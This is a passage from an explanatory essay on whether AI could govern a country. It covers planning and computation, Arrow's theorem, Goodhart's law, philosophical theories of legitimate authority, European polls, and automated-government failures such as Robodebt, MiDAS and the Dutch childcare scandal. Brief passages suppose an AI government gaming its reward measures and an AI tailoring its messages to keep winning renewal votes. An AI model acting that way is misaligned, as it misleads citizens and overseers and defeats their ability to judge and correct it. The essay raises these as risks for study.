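| Trading in pairs (n²) | 0.0001 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Balanced plan (n log n) | less than a billionth of a second | less than a millionth of a second |

The methods produce different results. A balanced plan guarantees enough coal for the steel but doesn't show whether people would have been better off with less steel and more yogurt. The result of pairwise trading depends on who trades first. Even with sparseness, planners can't treat yogurt and steel as separate problems, because both industries need workers and electricity. Fixed costs make the best plan even harder to find. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew even if it has no passengers, and no general method reliably finds the best plan quickly when many costs are like this. But Shalizi notes that fixed costs also undermine the standard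 proofs that markets give the best result.

Estimates of the computation needed to plan an economy can differ enormously. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) recall Engelhardt's earlier estimate that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need about 10.5 quintillion years to compute how to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people. The economist Allin Cottrell replied that the method was unsuitable and that a single machine doing 10^15 operations a second could solve the problem another way.

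Computing time is therefore a poor reason to think that a machine could never plan an economy. Finding the best plan would probably take too long for anyone ever to do it, but a country can function without the best plan.

### What people want and what they say

Before a computer can maximise anything, someone has to decide how much each good is worth compared with the others. Shalizi's planners have to know how many extra nappies would make up for one fewer bed sheet. Kantorovich avoided the question by maximising output in fixed proportions, such as three nappies for every towel, but someone still has to choose those proportions.

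Nobody could answer such questions about everything. At one second per product, rating 12 million products would take a person 139 days without sleep. But a superintelligence could divide the work among many people. To get 1,000 opinions on each product in a country of 40 million people, it would need each person to rate only 300 products, which would take five minutes.

People's answers about what they want might not be very useful. People often have no opinion about a thing until they have used it, and what they ask for can disappoint them. Shalizi thinks any plan would need constant feedback from the people living under it. Markets provide this through what sells and what doesn't, and he knows of no proposed alternative that is as rich and as easy to use.

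People also have reasons to lie. A patient who knows that the worst cases get operations first will exaggerate the pain. A factory manager who expects a harder target next year will understate what the factory can make. Economists can sometimes design rules that make honesty the best strategy, as in the experiments where people bid for computer games. But those bidders were spending their own money, and a government that gives operations to whoever needs them most can't judge need by willingness to pay. A superintelligence might be very good at spotting lies, though it would probably need a lot of surveillance.

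### When people respond to the plan

A plan also changes the society it describes. If a government predicts a petrol shortage and says so, drivers fill their tanks and create one. A planner can try to predict the reaction and allow for it, but people may then react to the revised plan. This is a version of Landgrebe and Smith's objection about a changing world, and it applies to human planners as well.

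The most familiar problem of this kind is Goodhart's law. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) describes it as people optimising for a measure once they know others will judge them by it, and losing sight of the aim behind it. Alexander jokes in a *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, that a factory judged by the number of products it makes would rather make ten million defective ones than 9,999,999 excellent ones.

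The results can be much worse than shoddy goods. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Satellite photographs of the fields might have helped, but a faster computer would not have, since it would have used the same figures.

An AI government would have far more measures than Mao's planners had, and could change them before people learned to game them. But the AI might game them itself. *What transactive energy already knows* points out that training by reward pushes a system towards the highest possible score, and that nothing in the process corrects the system when the score diverges from the real aim. An AI rewarded for reducing hospital waiting lists might find, as human managers have, that the quickest way is to make it harder to refer patients.

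### Arrow's theorem

Even with perfect information about what everyone wants, a machine would still have to combine those preferences into one decision. Suppose a country can spend some spare money on hospitals, schools or roads. A third of its citizens prefer hospitals, then schools, then roads. Another third prefer schools, then roads, then hospitals, and the rest prefer roads, then hospitals, then schools. Two-thirds then prefer hospitals to schools, two-thirds prefer schools to roads, and two-thirds prefer roads to hospitals. Whichever option the government chooses, there is another that two-thirds of citizens would rather have.

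The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a fault of majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for society. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
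- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule can logically meet all four conditions, so a superintelligence can't find one that does, just as it can't find a largest prime number.

It could drop one of the conditions, though, or use more information than rankings. If it knew how strongly people felt, it could choose the option with the greatest total benefit. But it would still have to decide how much each person's feelings should count, and people would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that has at least three possible outcomes and doesn't use chance either gives one voter all the power or sometimes lets people gain by lying about their preferences.

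The same theorems apply to parliaments, so Arrow's result is no reason to prefer human government. It does count against the hope that a sufficiently clever machine could discover what the people as a whole want, since in the hospital example no such collective preference exists.

### Whether AI could replace a bureaucracy

Officials, not planners with equations, do most of a government's work. Shalizi returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written with the political scientist Henry Farrell. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

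Their main reason is that officials constantly have to choose between aims that can't be measured on the same scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme of the 1930s, was meant to stimulate the economy and give the unemployed immediate help, but the policies that did most for one aim weren't always best for the other. An optimising machine needs a figure for how much of one aim is worth giving up for the other, and whoever supplies that figure makes the political decision.

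Farrell and Shalizi also think AI will miss things, because a statistical model, like a bureaucracy, simplifies the world into categories. The model gets better at common cases at the expense of rare ones. A benefits officer who meets a family that fits no category can reconsider what the rule is for, whereas an algorithm may put the family in the wrong category without flagging any uncertainty. If ministers judge their officials by AI-written reports, the officials will start tailoring their documents to get favorable reports.

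They do concede that language models can remove a good part of Hayek's difficulty, at least for knowledge that somebody has written down. Big organisations often don't realise what information they hold, because a file in a Nebraska field office might matter only to someone who has seen statistics from Florida. Language models can connect such records.

The essay is more convincing about the next few years than about superintelligence. Farrell and Shalizi limit their claim to AGI that descends from current technology, and AI's weakness with rare cases may not last. By definition, a superintelligence would handle a claim from a family in unusual circumstances better than the best benefits officer. The argument about competing aims would still apply, but human officials have no formula for weighing those aims either. They simply choose, and a machine could do the same. The objection would then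 concern the machine's authority to choose rather than its knowledge.

### Capacity or incentives

A machine's knowledge might also make little difference if ignorance isn't why governments fail. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, describes bureaucracy as society's way of "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and thinks AI could improve all of these. The economist James Broughel disagrees, arguing in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that agencies fail mostly because of their incentives, and that greater capacity would just help them produce better-looking justifications for what they were going to do anyway.

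Broughel's example is the American system for making regulations. An agency has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. This can work well. When a government watchdog surveyed 52 offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive change. Part of the reason is that a good comment used to take expertise and money to write, so an agency could assume that whoever sent one had something at stake.

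AI makes it very easy to write expert-sounding public comments on proposed regulations. Even before that, New York's attorney general found that almost 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation were fake. If agencies respond by ignoring comments, people with real knowledge will stop sending them, and the agencies will know less than they did before AI.

Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that creating them probably requires changes in the law. But he thinks AI could help, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to check what agencies do. AI might have a similar effect in dictatorships. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that autocrats often prefer loyal fools to capable officials, who might plot against them. AI could let an autocrat watch officials more closely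 or replace them altogether.

Replacing officials with AI would remove one of Broughel's problems, since software has no career to protect, though alignment would determine whether its aims were any better. His point about comments would still apply even to a well-aligned AI, because the people and firms that supply the government with information would still want things from it. A mining company would have the same reasons to mislead an AI regulator as a human one, and better tools for doing it.

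### Governing without a perfect plan

The simplest reply to Mises and Hayek is that an AI government wouldn't have to abolish markets. It could run the courts, set taxes and leave the production of goods like bread to private businesses, as most human governments do. The calculation debate would then have little bearing on it. Lange wanted to keep the market for consumer goods, and Shalizi, who is no admirer of markets, thinks they provide better feedback than any available alternative.

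Market prices also leave out a lot of information. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, note that prices may not reflect the harm from carbon emissions unless the state intervenes. An AI government would have to estimate that harm itself, as governments do now.

Hayek's argument may be weaker if AI also runs the businesses, because it relies on many people with different knowledge making different bets. If copies of one model owned every bakery, they might all make the same guess about the same street, and the price of bread would contain much less information. A government could require firms to use different models, though models trained on similar data may still agree more than people do.

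Planning inside a single organisation is much less controversial. Shalizi borrows Herbert Simon's image of a Martian whose telescope shows organisations in green and market transactions in red. The Martian would see mostly green, because most people work inside firms that plan their own activities. Shalizi thinks this planning works partly because a firm has a simple goal, profit. A superintelligence could probably run a supermarket chain on that basis. A health ministry doesn't have a goal that simple, and giving it one would encourage the gaming that Goodhart described.

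The best reply is that an AI government only needs to do better than human governments, which are far from optimal. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. A machine that tracked a few thousand could still miss the next crisis, but it would have a better chance of detecting it. None of the arguments about knowledge shows that the machine would do worse than the central bankers did.

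One advantage of human governments is that there are many of them. If one city sets a foolish housing policy, its neighbours can see the results and avoid it, whereas a single AI could make the same mistake everywhere at once. It might try different policies in different cities if it accounted for the chance that it was wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI would govern better in practice, and the trials so far mostly involve much smaller decisions than how to run a country.

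## Whether a machine could rule with legitimate authority

Even if the experiments went well and a machine governed better than any elected government ever had, it might have no right to give anyone orders. A stranger who could manage your money better than you do isn't entitled to take over your bank account. Governments do claim a similar right, since they tax people who never agreed to be taxed and jail those who refuse to pay.

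*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) distinguishes authority from legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy if it may rightly enforce them. A full right to rule requires both. Philosophers disagree about where that right comes from, and a machine could qualify much more easily under some of their theories than under others.

### Doing better by obeying

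The most favourable theory is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which holds that an authority's job is to help people do what they already have good reason to do. The authority's orders bind them if they would act on those reasons better by obeying than by working things out for themselves.

Everyone who fishes in a bay, for example, has a reason not to empty it, but nobody can tell from a boat how many fish are left. Suppose a skipper takes a safe catch in six years out of ten when she relies on her own judgement, and in nine when she follows a machine's quota. By Raz's test, the machine has authority over the size of her catch. On Raz's account, the quota should also replace her judgement rather than be one more opinion for her to weigh. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she will catch what she would have caught anyway, and her catch will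 still be safe in only six years out of ten.

This test doesn't require a ruler to be human or elected. A superintelligence might pass it for more people than a human government does. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might have no duty to follow the government's view on which drugs are safe, because she can judge that at least as well herself. That reason wouldn't apply to a machine that outperforms every pharmacologist.

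In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Even if a machine could pick a better husband for a woman than she could, it would not gain the right to pick him. A country may face similar choices, such as whether to become independent. If it is more important that the people make that choice themselves than that they make it correctly, the machine's better judgement gives it no authority over the choice.

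Many critics think Raz left out something more basic. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democracy legitimate. Hershovitz also objects that it gives no grounds for denying legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator, and *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger criticism than the complaint that Raz put no limits on what an authority may order. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* doubts that anyone can explain a right to rule without asking whether the decision-making procedure is itself moral. A defender of machine rule could accept that an expert dictator would be legitimate, since our horror of dictators comes from real ones, who mostly served themselves.

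Raz's own conditions are a bigger problem for a machine. People need to be able to know that an authority passes the test, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they can. The skipper may at least be able to find out, because scientists can survey the fish a few years later, but no similar survey can show whether a budget was fair.

*Authority and Expertise* points out that citizens with different values may also have reason to follow different experts, in which case no single expert has authority over them all. Superintelligence would not necessarily solve this. A devout Catholic and a secular socialist might each do best by following a model that shared their values, and the two models would give conflicting orders about schools. Under Raz's theory, then, a machine has plenty of authority where people share an aim, as the skippers do,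 but much less where they disagree about what to aim for.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them any right to govern. He asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than a patient, but is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has agreed. Most citizens have never agreed to be governed, so a government needs some other justification.

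Estlund thinks the justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but includes many that are merely wrong. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably refuse to live under laws based on it.

Accuracy still matters in this theory. Estlund notes that tossing a coin would be as fair as voting and much cheaper, but nobody would accept laws made that way. Democracy only has to be more accurate than a coin toss and the most accurate procedure that all qualified people could accept. Its laws then bind people even when the laws are mistaken, just as a jailer has to respect a jury's verdict that he thinks is wrong.

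The economist Bryan Caplan, who would give experts more power, argued with Estlund about this in 2006. In *On Bosses*, published in Cato Unbound, Estlund conceded that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would, and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best", if true, is a far better justification than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

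A machine is in some ways a better candidate to rule than Caplan's economists. Citizens can fairly resent having other citizens' judgement ranked above their own, but a machine's judgement would rank above everyone's. Its superiority might also become impossible for a reasonable person to deny, as it already is in chess. Estlund's theory would then have no obvious objection to machine rule, because the machine would be both more accurate than democracy and acceptable to every qualified point of view.

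Unlike chess, government has no agreed test of success. Choosing between the interests of pensioners and parents depends partly on values, and a machine's values come from its training. A pensioner would be neither crazy nor vicious to object that a company in California decided how much her old age should count. Estlund's objection therefore looks strong against a machine that sets a country's aims, but much weaker against one that forecasts tax revenue.

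### An equal say

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a different reason for letting everyone share in making the rules. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarises his argument. Justice requires advancing everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what equal treatment involves, and everyone's understanding is limited. They still have to share one set of laws. So a government has to treat people as equals "in ways they can see", as he writes in *The Constitution of Equality*. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he says a democratic assembly does this by giving each person an equal say.

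A machine could weigh everyone's interests impartially and still fail this test, because nobody could see that it was doing so. Even if researchers learned to read a model's workings well enough to confirm that it was impartial, citizens would still lack a say. They would be equal only in the way Estlund's coin makes them equal, where everyone has the same chance of changing the result "since no one has any".

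A machine that asked all citizens what they want and gave each answer the same weight would still not have fully legitimate authority. Voters can elect people who will change how votes are counted or what the government asks them about, but people who only answered a machine's questions would have no control over what it did with the answers.

Under Christiano's theory, a parliament's democratic authority also ends when it violates the democratic and liberal rights that rest on the same principle of equality. A parliament that permanently handed its power to a machine would abolish the equal say that gave it authority, so on this view it would probably have no right to do so.

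### Decisions that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher worries less about a sudden handover than about officials relying on software that they don't understand. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms, and argues:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
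3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's illustration is an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is free shelf space, so different products end up side by side. The system wastes less space, and the workers know what it is for, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that courts and tax offices will come to work like this. He thinks someone a tax office's algorithm picks for an audit should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the choice, not just know what the system is for.

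Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials miss, and could treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious prejudices, so Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of them. He would like to keep these benefits and have the public understand how decisions are made, but he finds each remedy he considers inadequate on its own. Human reviewers can't check reasoning they can't follow. If only a few experts can follow it, the public has to defer to them instead. Citizens who record officials get more evidence, but they still can't tell how an algorithm used it.

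Another remedy is to give everyone an AI assistant to explain the government's AI. Danaher was sceptical of this in 2016 because the most successful human-computer chess teams were those in which the human deferred to the computer, so people might simply defer to the assistant as well. The remedy looks more promising now because a chatbot can explain a tax rule to almost anyone, as many times as they like. But it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot's explanation of a decision gives the real cause or only a plausible one.

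The philosopher Seth Lazar asks for a somewhat different explanation. He argues that power over other people must be exercised through proper procedures by those with the authority to use it. Otherwise it threatens individual liberty, equality between citizens and their collective self-determination. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to determine that their rulers meet these conditions, which they can't do unless the rulers explain their decisions.

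Suppose a machine stops a woman's disability benefit. On Lazar's account, she and her neighbours need to know whether the law let it use her medical records and whether it applied the same rule to everyone. They don't need to understand every calculation it made. This makes some explanations easier to give than Danaher's standard might suggest. But if the machine reported that it had followed the law, the woman would still need an independent way to check before she could trust it.

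Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher oversimplifies. Secrecy in a human government is wrong because of its consequences, such as officials failing in their obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics can't just apply the standards for human rulers and need a new argument.

This defence of the machine is rather uncomfortable, because the machine escapes criticism only by being unable to owe anyone anything. *Political Authority and Expertise* quotes a view that would disqualify such a ruler: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable". On this view, nobody can issue orders that override your own judgement unless the two of you are already in a relationship of accountability, and it is hard to see how something with no obligations could be in one.

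### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a related problem the "responsibility gap". The makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for a particular decision, and blaming the machine seems pointless. There might therefore be nobody to hold responsible for a serious harm.

Suppose an AI running a health ministry closes a small maternity ward, and a woman bleeds to death on the longer drive to hospital. The government can compensate her family and replace the AI. But the family may also want someone to blame, and an apology from a person who has to live with what happened.

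One solution is to name someone in advance to take responsibility for what the AI does. Politicians sometimes take responsibility for things they didn't do, as Lord Carrington did when he resigned as British foreign secretary after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. This makes sense for a minister who could have chosen a different system or demanded more tests. But a minister with no real influence over the AI is just a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

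The gap may also be narrower than Matthias suggests, because people can be to blame for a risk without knowing how it will turn out. Someone who lets a tiger into a playground is at fault even if they had no idea which child it would attack. Ministers who gave an unpredictable machine control of hospitals would be open to the same criticism. This argument weakens with time, though, because after fifty years of machine rule most of the people who chose it would be dead.

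### Corporations, monarchs and central banks

People already live under powerful institutions that they didn't elect, and some have had responsibility gaps too. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found fault at every level of the company. But the manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990, because the law required proof that a senior individual was personally guilty, and prosecutors couldn't provide it. In 2007 Parliament changed the law so that courts could convict a company for how its management organised work.

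A legislature could try something similar for AI, but the taxpayers harmed by a government's AI would also pay its fines. A fine on a ferry company costs its shareholders money, which gives them a reason to appoint more careful managers.

Monarchs are the closest precedent for an unelected ruler with no fixed term. Those who kept their thrones in modern democracies mostly did so by giving up the power to make decisions. Ministers now decide in the monarch's name and take the blame, so it hardly matters that nobody can vote the monarch out. A handover to AI would reverse this arrangement, leaving the ceremonies to people and the decisions to an AI that nobody could vote out.

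Central banks are a much better example for supporters of machine rule. In 1997 a newly elected British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The government still sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the bank's governor has to explain in a public letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Parliament can take the power back by passing an ordinary law.

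An AI that set interest rates on the same terms could probably be about as legitimate as the bank's committee, provided some person still answered for its mistakes. Those terms would be difficult to extend to a whole government, because the bank is accountable to somebody else who chooses its target and can judge its excuses. If a machine chose the targets too, it would have no one else to answer to when it missed them.

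### Agreeing to be ruled

A country could hold a referendum on machine rule. A clear vote in favour would give the machine more actual consent than most governments can claim. John Locke tried to supply the missing consent for existing states by arguing that people consent when they enjoy a state's benefits. Estlund rejects this, because the point of requiring consent is to let people choose, and they can't choose something without realising it. So citizens would not consent to an AI government's rule just by using its excellent hospitals.

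Consent given under threat doesn't count either. Seeing no option except rule by AI, as an AI company employee told Teslo he did, is a poor basis for a free vote. If people had to choose between one company's AI and a rival's more dangerous one, those who voted for the safer one would mostly be acting out of fear of the other.

Estlund argues that a refusal to consent can be invalid too. Suppose a friend has helped you many times, and now she badly needs help clearing out a garage and asks you to work under her direction. If refusing would be wrong, Estlund thinks you have a duty to do as she asks, whether or not you agree. A supporter of machine rule could likewise argue that refusing a government that would save millions of lives is wrong, so nobody's actual consent is necessary. But in Estlund's example the friend gains no right to force you, and it isn't clearly wrong to refuse a ruler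 whose values you have good reason to doubt.

Consent that people can never withdraw raises a further problem. John Stuart Mill thought nobody could validly sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". A vote for permanent machine rule would go further, since it would also bind people not yet born. Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables in 1789 that a generation lasts about 19 years, and thought every law should expire after that time.

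A machine's mandate could expire in the same way unless voters renewed it, preferably more often than every 19 years. This would answer the objection in principle, but voters would need to know how well the machine was governing, and by then most of their information might come from the machine. It could keep winning because it governed well or because it tailored its messages to win each vote, and outside observers might not be able to tell which.

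### What the public thinks

Polls give some idea of whether people would believe a machine had the right to rule, though they can't settle whether it would actually have that right. In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 European adults. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. In May 2021, the university published a survey in which 51% of Europeans supported giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm.

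The apparent doubling of support for AI government in two years probably reflects a difference between the survey questions. According to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, the earlier survey was about AI making important decisions about running the country. The later one was about a more limited and more attractive proposal, which Pérez-Ortiz describes in *Will AI replace policymakers?* as reducing the number of MPs and giving their seats to an AI "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests".

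Someone could say yes to the proposal because they wanted fewer politicians, whatever replaced them. Parliament would also keep some human members, who could presumably outvote the algorithm. Respondents were also told that the AI would serve them, which is what a sceptic doubts. The university's headline, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, makes the proposal sound much more radical than it was.

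Support also varied widely between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of people in the UK opposed the idea, along with 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. If the survey's 2,769 respondents were split evenly across its 11 countries, each national sample had about 250 people and a margin of error of around six percentage points, so the German figure may not reflect a real majority. Younger people were more supportive, with more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 in favour, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*.

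A 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich helps explain why partial replacement is more popular. They asked 572 people to judge decisions in the European Union made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to see decision-making by AI alone as illegitimate.

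The people who ran the IE surveys think distrust of politicians explains much of the support. Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind them, said in 2019 that the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments (TechCentral). In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), his colleague Oscar Jonsson gave a similar explanation for the later result, pointing to a decades-long decline in people's belief in democracy.

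Distrust probably matters, since people compare a politician they know with an AI they have to imagine. But it doesn't explain the differences between countries very well. The British are not known for trusting their politicians, yet more than two-thirds of them rejected the idea. In China, where people usually tell pollsters that they trust their government, 75% supported it. The two countries are hard to compare, though, because Chinese respondents may not feel free to criticise the government and their national parliament has little power to lose. A better test would be whether, within each country, the people who trust politicians least are also the keenest on AI.

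Support in a poll is also a weak sign that people would accept an AI's authority, which would include obeying decisions they dislike. Voters who believe in elections usually obey a government they voted against. Someone who likes the idea of an algorithm that maximises their interests might be much less willing to obey it after it raised their taxes to pay for a hospital that serves other people.

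## What governments have already handed to machines

Governments have let software decide whom to suspect of fraud and who owes the state money, though no country has let a machine govern it. Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister. The systems with the longest records are much cruder than today's AI, and some did serious harm for years before anyone with the power to stop them did.

### Benefit systems that went wrong

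Australia's government began its Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, an Australian financial regulator. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then studied for six months on benefits. The software averaged the student's income to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the fortnights in which the student had truthfully reported none. Unless the student could prove otherwise, the government demanded money back. Students were especially likely to suffer from this because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points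 out.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and quotes the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

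People found the error almost immediately. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging. By then a tribunal had rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government didn't appeal those rulings, so no higher court had to decide whether the whole scheme was lawful.

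Michigan's unemployment agency gave its software even more power. In October 2013, the agency switched on MiDAS, a fraud-detection system that looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. MiDAS sometimes spread three months' wages evenly over the weeks before comparing them, the same averaging mistake that Robodebt made. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud, and the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

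The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and 93% of them were wrong. Claimants' lawyers had sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that year. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million, but some of the accused had already gone bankrupt.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is different because officials did look at the cases. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model gave no reasons for its scores. If officials found even a small fault, such as a missing signature, they could demand a whole year's benefit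 back.

Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL and a lawyer for some of the parents exposed what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The software was only one part of the problem, because the country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

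We can learn little from these systems about what a superintelligence could do, but more about the people who ran them. Robodebt's central operation was dividing by 26, and a competent accountant could have explained why that was wrong. All three governments made claimants prove their innocence because that was cheaper than having officials prove guilt. Michigan had also cut hundreds of jobs at the agency when it brought in MiDAS, so fewer people were left to notice mistakes.

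Ignorance wasn't the main problem in Australia, although a better machine would have got the sums right. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, expected to find out how such an unreliable method had been adopted. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme failed the public. An honest superintelligence would presumably have given ministers the same warning as the lawyers, and they could have ignored it too.

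### AI in American agencies

Some newer American systems also give companies a financial reason to accept the machine's answer. In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care they judge wasteful. Critics call this a bounty on denying care, according to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's essay *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security. A human clinician has to review each denial, but the company may earn less if the clinician disagrees with the AI.

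Schneier and Sanders point out that the same technology could approve necessary treatment faster if the government paid for that instead. The contract therefore matters at least as much as the model.

Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, used AI in a cruder way. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a DOGE employee had built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool used an older language model to classify each contract as "munchable" or not, meaning whether the department could do without the work, based on only the first few pages. It listed some contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. The department said staff reviewed the results before cancelling anything.

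Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that speculation about artificial general intelligence helped inspire DOGE. If an official's job is only to carry out the leader's programme, and a machine will soon do that without resisting, most officials seem unnecessary. Farrell contrasts this view with that of reformers who want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. AI could help with either aim. A benefits office could use it to carry out cuts before anyone objected, or to give staff time to deal with families whose cases don't fit the rules.

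### Drafting laws and sitting in cabinet

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and Rosário did not reveal that ChatGPT had written it until after the vote. The bill still needed the votes of elected councillors to become law. By the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI, according to Schneier on Security.

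The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plans. In April 2025 it approved an AI system that is supposed to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. The system would connect all the country's laws and court rulings in one database to help officials find contradictions, draft new laws and monitor their effects. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* explains that humans would set the limits and review the drafts, with an authorised person in command at every critical point.

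The United Arab Emirates has also made an AI system a non-voting advisory member of its cabinet. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that the National Artificial Intelligence System would join in January 2026. The same system advises every federal and government company board, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*. How often ministers follow its advice matters more than whether it is a member, but outsiders can't easily tell how often they do.

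In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, went further and announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a series of actions by itself. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. That measure is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a minister could add a chatbot to an old service and count it as transformed.

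The first four agents, launched the following month, sound much less autonomous than what the government had announced. One supports procurement teams, another helps to check tax records, a third finds information for customer service staff, and the last manages IT services and assists technicians, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. The government then created a single authority for AI and data and appointed a human minister to chair it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. The two-year deadline falls in 2028, so it is too early to call the plan a failure.

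### Albania's AI minister

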